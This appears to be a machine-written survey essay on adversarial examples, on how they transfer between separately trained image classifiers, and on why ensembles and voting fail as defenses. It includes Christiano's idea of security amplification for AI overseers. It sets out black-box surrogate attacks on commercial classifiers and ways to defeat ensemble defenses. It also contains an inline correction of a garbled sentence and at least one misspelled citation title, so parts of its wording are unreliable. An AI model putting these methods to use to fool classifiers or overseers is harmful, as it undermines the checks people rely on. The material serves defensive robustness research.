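# Transfer of adversarial examples between models and the failure of ensemble defenses

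## Adversarial examples, ensembles and the question of combining many model calls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck", usually with a confidence score. Malware detectors, speech recognisers, game-playing programs and language models fail in similar ways. One natural remedy is to run several models, or one model several times, and combine the answers. People already combine the judgments of doctors and jurors, and engineers combine the outputs of flight computers. This works well when the errors are accidental, but it is much less clear whether it works when someone is deliberately looking for them.

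Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They did this to randomly chosen photographs for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, and got the label "ostrich" for every one they displayed, though the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. On images of handwritten digits, such changes did far more damage than random noise. Noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

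The best-known single case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each number that makes up the image they computed the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering that number slightly would increase the network's error. Then they moved every number by the same small step in the harmful direction. In symbols,

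x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the measure of error and ε the size of the step. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures are the same panda. Nor had anyone smuggled in a faint gibbon: shown the pattern of changes alone, the network gave "nematode", at 8.2%.

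### What the attacker may change and know

An attacker with no limits could paint a gibbon over the panda, making "gibbon" the right answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input the attacker is allowed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write this condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original and the changed input. For images, D is most often the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 means that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than eight steps, about 3% of the range. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers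 need not respect any such limit, but argue that a model which fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model answers correctly under attack within a stated budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one CIFAR-10 model, from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, that classifies 88.74% of clean images correctly and 66.10% under attack at 8/255. The attack therefore removes about a quarter of the model's correct answers, even though it was trained specifically to resist attacks.

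The 66.10% figure is an upper bound, since a better search for attacks could only lower it. Computing the true worst case over every permitted change is usually infeasible, so the leaderboard runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The alternative is certified robustness, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given input, but such proofs exist mostly for small budgets.

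Attacks also differ in their goals. The ostrich experiment was a targeted attack, since the researchers chose the wrong label in advance. The panda attack was untargeted and aimed only to move the image from "panda" to any other label. The difference matters more when several models vote. If an untargeted attack leads five models to five different wrong labels, no label has a majority, and the attacker has disrupted the vote without controlling the result. If a targeted attack makes all five output "ostrich", the attacker has chosen the group's answer.

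Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, which may be a single model or a combined system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for an attacker who can only observe the target's outputs, while Carlini and colleagues allow for varying degrees of access, such as a limited number of queries or some access to the training data. A black-box attacker can query the target many times and learn from its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a surrogate model that they have full access to and try them on the target. When an example built on one model also fools another, it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this happen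 between networks that shared no training images. Transfer is the main reason to doubt that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

Carlini and colleagues argue that anyone testing a defense should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. They take the rule from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract by querying. This allows new random numbers for each answer, but not one random vector added to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector by subtraction.

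An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. Resistance to weaker attacks is little evidence that a defense works, because the defense may only be masking its gradients. Gradient masking scrambles or flattens the gradients so that the usual search fails, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can get around it, for instance by searching with a different loss function. Adaptive testing is also hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers of all thirteen had tried to attack them adaptively. No single attack method would have worked on all of them.

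### What voting does to random errors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or several calls to one model, into one answer using a fixed procedure called the aggregation rule. Three rules are common. Averaging takes the mean of the members' confidences and returns the label with the highest mean. Majority voting counts each member's answer once. Under rejection, the system gives no answer, or discards the output, if any member objects. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, describe a less strict form of rejection in which several language-model checkers vote on generated text and the system regenerates it until enough of them approve.

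Voting and averaging can give different answers. Suppose two members of an ensemble put 60% on the correct one of two labels and a third puts 5% on it. The vote is two to one for the correct label, but its average probability is about 42%, so averaging picks the wrong label because one very confident member outweighs two mildly confident ones. An attacker may therefore need to fool only one member badly to defeat averaging, but must fool more than half of them to defeat voting, and all of them if the system rejects any input that a single member flags. Rejection is the strictest rule, but it causes more false alarms. If each of five members independently flags 10% of harmless inputs, the system refuses 41% of them.

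The case for voting is simple arithmetic. Take five voters, each wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three are:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is 0.86%, less than a tenth of a single voter's error rate. With eleven voters it is about 0.03%. The calculation isn't specific to machines, and the method is very hard to beat for accidental errors.

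But the calculation holds only if each voter has a 10% chance of being wrong on the input in question and the voters' errors are independent there. A 10% error rate measured on a test set doesn't establish either condition. If the five models all fail on the same tenth of inputs, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. In the extreme case, the voters are five copies of one deterministic model, and the other four votes add nothing.

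Fresh randomness in each call helps less than one might hope. If an attacker has found an input on which each call fails 60% of the time, and the calls are independent, a majority vote of five calls is wrong 68% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding votes reduces the error only when each call is more likely right than wrong, and the attacker searches for inputs where the opposite is true. Such inputs can be exploited even if they rarely occur by chance, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find the rare ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

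### Reliability amplification and security amplification

In October 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), separated these two problems and named them. He was concerned with the overseer, meaning the person, model or combination of them that judges an AI system's outputs. Training a system to win an overseer's approval tends to produce outputs that the overseer wrongly approves of, so rare blind spots are a problem even when nobody malicious is involved.

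Reliability amplification is the problem of combining model calls to lower the probability of a random failure on any fixed input. Christiano's scheme uses three copies of an agent, which discuss a decision, each propose an action and vote on the proposals. If each copy independently goes bad with probability ε, two or more go bad with probability about 3ε², so a 1% risk falls to roughly 0.03%. When only one copy is bad, the two good ones have to recognise a good proposal, and the gain depends on how well they do this.

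Security amplification is the problem of combining model calls so that inputs that cause failure are harder to find. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses himself as an example to explain why adding more copies doesn't solve it. He supposes that one day in a million he might have an urge to wreck everything, in which case other copies of him could outvote the one with the urge. But if ten copies of him saw a clever enough argument for sabotage, it would persuade all of them.

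He considered measuring security by the probability that a random input is bad, but preferred to measure it by how hard a bad input is to find. If the search takes exponentially long, nobody will encounter the input in practice. He also wanted each round of amplification to roughly double the time an attack takes, rather than add a fixed amount of work, since thirty doublings make a search about a billion times longer.

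This is a little at odds with how attack researchers usually talk. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense is no more robust if it only raises the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten. Both positions seem to me to approximate one rule, that protection depends on the size of the delay, since an attacker with a computer can easily absorb a tenfold delay but may be stopped by a billionfold one.

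[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "The two positions are compatible, since a tenfold delay is nothing to an attacker with a computer and a billionfold delay may be everything."]

Christiano also tried to estimate how hard it is to find a question that corrupts a careful human overseer. He imagined drawing questions at random by any sensible, well-meaning method and counting the draws needed to hit one. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million draws would include no such question, unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ draws, and unsure in between. These figures are intuitions that no experiment has tested, and he said the underlying definition could not be the right one.

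Christiano proposed making attacks harder by restricting what each call sees, without any voting. In his scheme, which he called meta-execution, no copy of the agent sees the whole input. Suppose an agent goes wrong whenever it reads a particular three-word phrase. If each word goes to a different copy, and other copies reason about the sentence through questions and answers, perhaps no copy ever sees the phrase. The attacker must then get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which should be harder. Researchers have since proved guarantees for classifiers whose calls each see only part of an input, a related idea in a much simpler setting. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. The cryptographer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could secure a system against attackers cleverer than its builders.

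He also wrote that security amplification would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the human overseer, not those that the learning process introduces. No person takes that panda for a gibbon. The error comes from how the network learned, so his method was not meant to fix it, and an AI overseer built from a trained network would have errors of the same kind. He thought the method could start only from a system that random inputs seldom break.

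The question is therefore whether combining many model calls makes it harder for an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and has a fixed perturbation budget to find an input that defeats the combination. This is narrower than whether ensembles are more accurate, which they often are. If combining calls does make attacks harder, it matters how fast the difficulty grows with the number of calls, and whether the growth comes from the voting or from differences in what the models have learned and what input each call receives.

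## Experiments on transfer between separately trained models

Researchers can easily test whether a second model would catch the first model's mistakes. They train two models separately, build adversarial images using model A's gradients and no information from model B, and then give the images to B.

The result depends heavily on which images the experimenter counts. If B misclassifies 10% of ordinary photographs, it would misclassify roughly a tenth of the altered ones even if the attack had done nothing. The sound procedure is therefore to count only images that both models classify correctly before the attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the most popular score, the fooling rate, which is the share of the examples fooling A that also fool B. If 800 examples fool A and 320 of those fool B, the rate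 is 40%. In a targeted attack, an example counts only if B gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Some studies instead report B's remaining accuracy, so a low number means strong transfer. Some studies also don't filter the images, which inflates the apparent success of the attack.

A transfer test also needs a comparison with random noise of the same size. Enough noise will make any classifier fail, so a failure that noise would also have caused is not evidence that A and B share a weakness.

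### Early experiments on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first such test on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. For each network, they then searched for the smallest changes to the test digits that made it misclassify all of them, and tested the other two networks on the altered digits.

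At that minimum size, few of the examples transferred. Networks trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of them, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% of images with random noise of the same strength. The researchers then enlarged the same perturbations to an average of 0.1, up from about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Networks trained on the other half misclassified 22% to 50% of the enlarged examples, but still fewer than 3% of images with noise of that strength. The two networks trained on the same half misclassified 96% to 98% of each other's enlarged examples.

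Training on different data considerably reduced transfer, but the networks' errors were still far from independent. A network that ordinarily misread one digit in fifty misread between a fifth and a half of the digits that had been altered to fool a different network. The calculation that favours voting does not account for errors correlated in this way.

Transfer also depended on which model the examples were built on, and an attacker can choose that model. In another of their tests, models of different designs were trained on the same digits. Examples built on a small neural network fooled a simple linear classifier 28.9% of the time, while examples built on the linear classifier, with perturbations of about the same size, fooled the network only 2% of the time.

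The models above were all neural networks or close relatives of them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between entirely different learning methods. They used five methods: a neural network; logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values; a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin; a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to individual pixels; and nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar training images.

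The first experiment tested transfer within each method, using five models trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples built on one logistic regression model fooled another more than 94% of the time, and the rate for neural networks was at least 49%. The other three methods were less vulnerable. The second experiment used one model of each kind, trained on the full training set, and tested every pairing. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built on the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were built on. Part of that spread is an artefact of the attack on the decision tree, which could not be scaled up to match the others and produced much smaller perturbations.

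Papernot and colleagues also combined the five models into an ensemble that output their most common prediction. Adversarial examples built on the logistic regression model, one of the five, fooled the ensemble 44.14% of the time. The attacker had full knowledge of that model and made no attempt to fool the other four.

The vote did worse than its best member, since no set of examples fooled the neural network more than 38.27% of the time. But it was wrong on only 44% of these examples, while the support vector machine and the decision tree must each have been wrong on at least 79%. This is most likely because the wrong votes often went to different digits, so the correct digit could win with few votes. A targeted attack that made the weak models choose the same wrong digit would have removed this advantage.

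### Building a surrogate from the target's own answers

All these experiments gave the attacker a comparable model and plenty of training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested an attacker who had neither. Their target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded the MNIST training set and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its design or parameters, but they could send it an image and receive a label.

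The researchers had the MetaMind service label 150 digits and trained a rough surrogate model on the answers. They used the surrogate's gradients to produce new images in the directions where its output changed fastest, had the service label those too, and retrained the surrogate. After six rounds, the surrogate was only 81.2% accurate on ordinary digits, but adversarial examples built on it fooled the MetaMind classifier 84.24% of the time. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate reached only 67% accuracy, but its examples still succeeded 78.72% of the time.

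The surrogate can therefore be poor at the task, as long as it errs on the same inputs as the target. In the other 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues used logistic regression surrogates to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, they made Amazon's classifier misclassify 96.19% of their adversarial examples and Google's misclassify 88.94%. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, so that attack transferred between models of the same type. Google had not disclosed its method.

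The rates look more alarming than they should, for two reasons. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly ten times the 8/255 now usual for small photographs. People can still read a digit after a change that large because digits are mostly pure black and white, but it would be obvious in a photograph. The Amazon classifier also misread about 8% of ordinary digits, and the experiment didn't exclude those errors. Even so, the method needs only labels from the target, so it can also be used against ten models behind one interface.

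### One surrogate against four other ImageNet networks

Results on digits do not always carry over to photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, which has a thousand possible labels. The five networks tested were GoogLeNet, VGG-16, and three versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The test used 100 images drawn at random from those in the ImageNet validation set that all five networks classified correctly, so that mistakes the networks already made on the original images would not count as transfer.

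They then built untargeted examples on each network in turn and measured the accuracy of the other four on them. Accuracy ranged from 5%, for GoogLeNet on examples built on VGG-16, to 39%, for ResNet-152 on examples built on GoogLeNet. Having a similar design made surprisingly little difference. ResNet-50 kept 18% accuracy on examples from ResNet-152 and 17% on examples from VGG-16, which has a quite different design. This is discouraging for attempts to make an ensemble safe by picking networks from different families.

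Examples built on one network could make others misclassify an image, but targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, rarely transferred. For each image, the researchers chose a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one. Every targeted example produced that label on the network it was built on, but other networks gave it at most 4% of the time, and sometimes never. Larger distortions did not raise this rate, but building the examples against several networks at once raised it a great deal.

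These accuracies limit how often a majority vote among the five networks could have been correct. On the 100 examples built on VGG-16, the networks classified 22%, 17%, 17%, 5% and, for VGG-16 itself, 0% correctly, for a total of 61 correct votes. A correct majority takes three votes on the same image, so the vote could have been correct on at most 20 of the 100 images. For examples built on GoogLeNet, which transferred worst, the same calculation gives at most 43. A rule under which the most common answer wins, even with only two votes, might have been correct on somewhat more.

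An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from the majority vote must get two networks besides the one already attacked to output the chosen label. The most successful single surrogate, ResNet-101, got that label from the other four networks only nine times in total across the 100 images, so the attacker could have controlled the majority's answer on at most four images. The vote therefore looks strong when only one specific wrong answer does damage, at least against an attacker with one surrogate, but it offers little protection when any wrong answer does.

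Liu and colleagues also sent examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose models, data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples built on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% received labels close to the target. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so these figures are rough, but they match the pattern in the controlled test.

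### Why failed transfer is weak evidence of safety

Transferred attacks tend to need larger perturbations than direct ones. Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale. They could fool a network directly with a distortion under 2, but those examples transferred poorly, so they raised the distortion to about 23 for their main experiments. A root mean square can never exceed the largest single change, so an attacker limited to changes of 8/255, or to the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, could not produce such images. When Liu and colleagues moved images along VGG-16's gradient until ResNet-152 also failed, some images fooled ResNet-152 early, but it took a distortion of about 81 before all of them did.

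Gu and colleagues describe a measure of how much an attacker loses by not having access to the target model, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Liang and others. It uses two perturbations made within the same budget, one built on the surrogate and one built directly on the target. The measure is the change that the first causes in the target's output, divided by the change that the second causes. A ratio near 1 means the attacker loses almost nothing by using the surrogate, while a ratio near 0 means the target is much more vulnerable to a direct attack than the transfer test suggests.

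A failed transfer attack can mislead anyone evaluating a defense, because the attacker in a transfer test never searches against the target. Examples that transfer prove that the two models share failures, so they set a lower bound on the target's vulnerability. If the examples fail, the test shows only that this surrogate and this method did not fool the target. In Liu and colleagues' targeted experiments, five networks seemed almost immune to one another's examples, yet direct attacks succeeded against all five every time.

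Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They derive conditions on the data under which simple kinds of model must share adversarial examples, and construct cases in which transfer does not occur. They infer that it may be possible to defend a model against transferred attacks even if it remains vulnerable to direct ones. An ensemble could easily be such a defense. Its members might disagree enough to resist examples built on a single outside model, while a search using the gradients of the whole ensemble still finds an input that defeats it.

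Average transfer rates between pairs of models are also a crude guide to how a majority vote will do, because the vote depends on whether the members fail on the same image. Suppose A's examples fool each of five other models 40% of the time. The majority could fail on 40% of images if the same images fool all five models, or on none if no image fools more than two. Pairwise rates can't distinguish these cases unless the rates are extreme, as they were for the untargeted examples in Liu and colleagues' test. They also don't show how the difficulty of an attack grows with the number of calls.

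### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Attacks have improved greatly since 2016. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same settings. The surrogate was ResNet-50, the budget was 16/255, and the test set held 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The targets included seven ordinarily trained networks. Four of these were vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. The table gives the percentage of examples that each network misclassified for four of the untargeted attacks.

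| Network tested | One large step | Ten small steps | Ten small steps with momentum | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 | 97.1 |
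| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 96.3 |

In the first two columns of figures, the one-step method, which is the panda attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, fools its own surrogate only half the time. Taking ten small steps fools the surrogate almost always, yet transfers worse to every one of the other seven networks. The longer search overfits to quirks of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share. Much of the progress since then has come from preventing this. Momentum carries over part of each earlier step so that the search doesn't follow every local irregularity in the loss. Many later methods compute the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation has to work on all of them. OPS, the strongest of the methods that altered the image in this way, combines many such operations with random perturbations.

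With OPS, adversarial examples made on one ordinary surrogate fool each of the seven other networks more than 90% of the time. A majority vote of those seven would have been correct on at most about 6% of images, because together they gave only about 25 correct answers per 100 images, and a correct majority needs four on the same image. The older view that a transferred example works on some models and fails on others still holds for the simple attacks in the table, but not for the best ones.

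The perturbation budget is four times what RobustBench allows for ImageNet. The score also counts every misread example, including any that the target would have misread unaltered. This seems to inflate the scores considerably for one target, a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples together with their correct labels. Many of the weaker attacks scored within a point or so of 40% against that network, whatever their method, probably because a good part of the 40% consists of its ordinary errors. OPS scored 60.9%, so it caused many errors there too, but on fewer than 60.9% of the examples. Wang and colleagues also complain that many newly published attacks fail to beat older ones, because their inventors compared them with weak rivals.

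The surrogate in that benchmark was an ordinary network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked what happens when the attacker uses an adversarially trained one. They took four small architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, as surrogates. The targets were eight larger architectures, again in both versions. With a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 ImageNet images, the average accuracy the targets had left was as follows:

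| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Lower numbers mean stronger transfer, so adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, and the difference was very large against adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues do not describe filtering out images that the targets misclassify unaltered, so the absolute figures are somewhat too low. Comparisons within each column are still valid because the targets and their ordinary errors are the same in both rows. The researchers conclude that every published robust model is also a good tool for attacking other robust models.

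Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, confirm half of this and contradict the other half. They ran nine attacks, including OPS, across 181 models, at the smaller budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They call a model defended if its makers trained or built it to resist attacks. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did modestly better on average, as in the other study, lowering accuracy by at least 4.61 percentage points more on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates did much better, by 49.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 on ImageNet.

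The two studies differ in budget, attacks and models, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. It is plausibly the budget, since the ImageNet perturbations of Awad and colleagues could be four times as large. For now, it is safer to say that adversarially trained models make better surrogates against models like themselves than to say they are better in general. This also affects how to read older work, because Fenaux and colleagues calculate that tests using only undefended surrogates can understate the accuracy an attack removes by a factor of up to 3.73. The understatement is worst for defended targets, which are the ones people would want to rely on.

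They propose that a defender can gain by concealing whether a model is defended, because an attacker who guesses wrong picks the wrong surrogate. This is sensible in practice, but it gives no protection under Carlini and colleagues' rule for testing defenses, under which the attacker knows the defense and can pick the matching kind of surrogate. An ensemble of defended and undefended models would be harder to attack, since neither kind of surrogate suits all of its members, though the attacker's obvious response is to use both kinds.

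## Explanations of why different models fail on the same inputs

Researchers have proposed several explanations of transfer, with different implications for ensembles. If models all learn nearly the same function, adding more models trained the same way will help little. Another explanation is that the training images contain patterns that every accurate model learns, in which case even models with very different designs will fail on the same inputs.

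### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the way linear models add up many small changes. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n input numbers by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each move can be too small to notice while the change in the sum grows with n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their sum grows only with about √n. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 input numbers, the random changes have nearly 400 times less effect.

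Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks are nearly linear because designers choose them to be easy to train. If so, any sufficiently large change that points partly along the gradient will raise the error. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and two models can fail in the same region without matching exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues also hypothesized that these networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that such a classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of that data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the similarity in weights with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

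To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear one and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to the patterns it has learned. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The difference supports the idea, but random guesses among nine wrong digits would agree only about 11% of the time, so even the much less linear RBF network agreed with the deep network surprisingly often. The researchers attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and conceded that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

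On this account, an ensemble of similar networks should be nearly as vulnerable as a single one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digits, varying only the random choices made in training, and built adversarial examples by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed to fool one member. A single network of this kind misclassified 89.4% of the examples designed to fool it.

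Many neural networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account of adversarial examples, which it says predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. It found that many region boundaries separated them, and that the attack's direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of boundaries doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each one, and a curve with hundreds of tiny bends can still be nearly straight.

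### What averaging gains if the members are linear

The linear account makes it possible to calculate how much averaging should help. Take n linear classifiers that choose between two labels. For an image x, classifier i computes wᵢ·x + bᵢ and is right when the result is positive. Scale each classifier so its weight vector has length 1, and suppose they all give the image the same positive score, m. An attacker can then fool any one of them by moving the image a distance m directly against its weight vector. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors, so ρ is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

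The averaged classifier also gives the image the score m, but its weight vector w̄ is shorter, because the members' weights partly cancel:

‖w̄‖² = [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The first n in the bracket comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the rest comes from the n(n − 1) pairings of different vectors. The distance to an error is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

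m / ‖w̄‖ = m × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With 100 members, averaging multiplies the distance by 10 at ρ = 0, 1.41 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.05 at ρ = 0.9. The factor cannot exceed 1/√ρ however many members are added, so at ρ = 0.5 the first 100 provide almost all the possible gain.

To win a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only 51 of the 100 members. The same formula with 51 in place of n gives distances of 7.1, 1.40 and 1.05, so voting does somewhat worse than averaging when the members are very different. If any single member can reject an input, the attacker must fool all 100, and the distances are the same as for averaging.

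Even in the best case, averaging linear models takes four times as many members to double the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Adding members doesn't make that perturbation harder to find, because an attacker who knows the weights can compute the best one in a single step. Christiano's security amplification, by contrast, was meant to make failures harder to find.

The toy model assumes equal scores, which makes averaging look better than it is in practice, where one very confident member can make the average wrong. The formula also measures straight-line distance, while most image benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. If each classifier uses a separate set of pixels, their weights are at right angles and the formula predicts a tenfold gain. But under a per-pixel limit, the attacker can change every set at once without making a larger change to any pixel, so averaging gains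 nothing if the members are equally sensitive to such changes. Real networks are also nonlinear, so the angle between two models' gradients may change considerably as the attacker moves away from the original image.

### Gradients and decision boundaries on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks. The cosine between two networks' gradients, averaged over the images, was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles. This counts against the linear account, because networks that all resembled one linear classifier would have similar gradients. The networks' mistakes also differed. When two networks both misclassified an example built on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases, though that is still far above chance with a thousand possible labels.

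The cosines between the networks' gradients were small but larger than the 0.003 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so the gradients shared a small common component. If the cosine were 0.02 and the networks were linear and equally sensitive, an attacker following one network's gradient would have to go fifty times as far to fool the second. That at least agrees with the finding that examples transferred well only at large distortions. At the same cosine, the averaging formula implies that an attacker would have to go 2.2 times as far to fool an ensemble of five networks and 5.8 times as far to fool one of a hundred, which would make an ensemble a useful defense.

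Different models may fail on the same inputs because their decision boundaries, where their answers change, are close to each other. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. Each of the five networks recognised the fish only within a central area, and the edges of these areas nearly matched. Far outside them, the networks gave different labels. This fits the earlier result that untargeted examples transfer and targeted ones rarely do, though this evidence comes from one photograph altered along only two directions.

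Two networks can have nearly perpendicular gradients and nearly matching boundaries if the networks are curved, because the gradient gives the steepest direction only at the starting image. Liu and colleagues found direct signs of curvature when they moved the image the opposite way along the gradient. This should have made the networks more confident in the correct label, but the image still reached a boundary sooner than it did along a random direction. This cannot happen with a linear classifier with two labels. Some defenders train their ensembles to have low gradient similarity, but it may be a poor guide to whether the members fail on the same inputs.

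### A shared space of adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues (2017) studied how many independent directions an attacker could use by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raised the model's error enough to cause a mistake. If a perturbation of a given length must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to do this, at most 1/α² such directions can exist.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (Tramèr et al., 2017) measured how many directions of perturbation fool two models at once. The tests used MNIST, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 5 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a simple network, an average of 44.28 directions per image caused errors, and 24.87 of those also fooled a deeper network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional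 networks, the usual design for image models at the time, the averages were only 15.18 directions found and 2.24 transferred. The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from one pair of simple networks.

Under the same approximation, the number of directions also grows with the square of the permitted perturbation length, so halving that length would leave about 11 directions on the first network instead of 44. A length of 5 is generous, since Goodfellow shows images of a 4 and a 9 from the same collection that are only 2.83 apart.

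A large shared space is bad for ensembles because it gives an attacker many directions to try against each additional member, so a small one, like that of the convolutional pair, is more promising. Tramèr and colleagues counted only directions shared by two models. Like pairwise transfer rates, those counts don't show how a large ensemble would vote.

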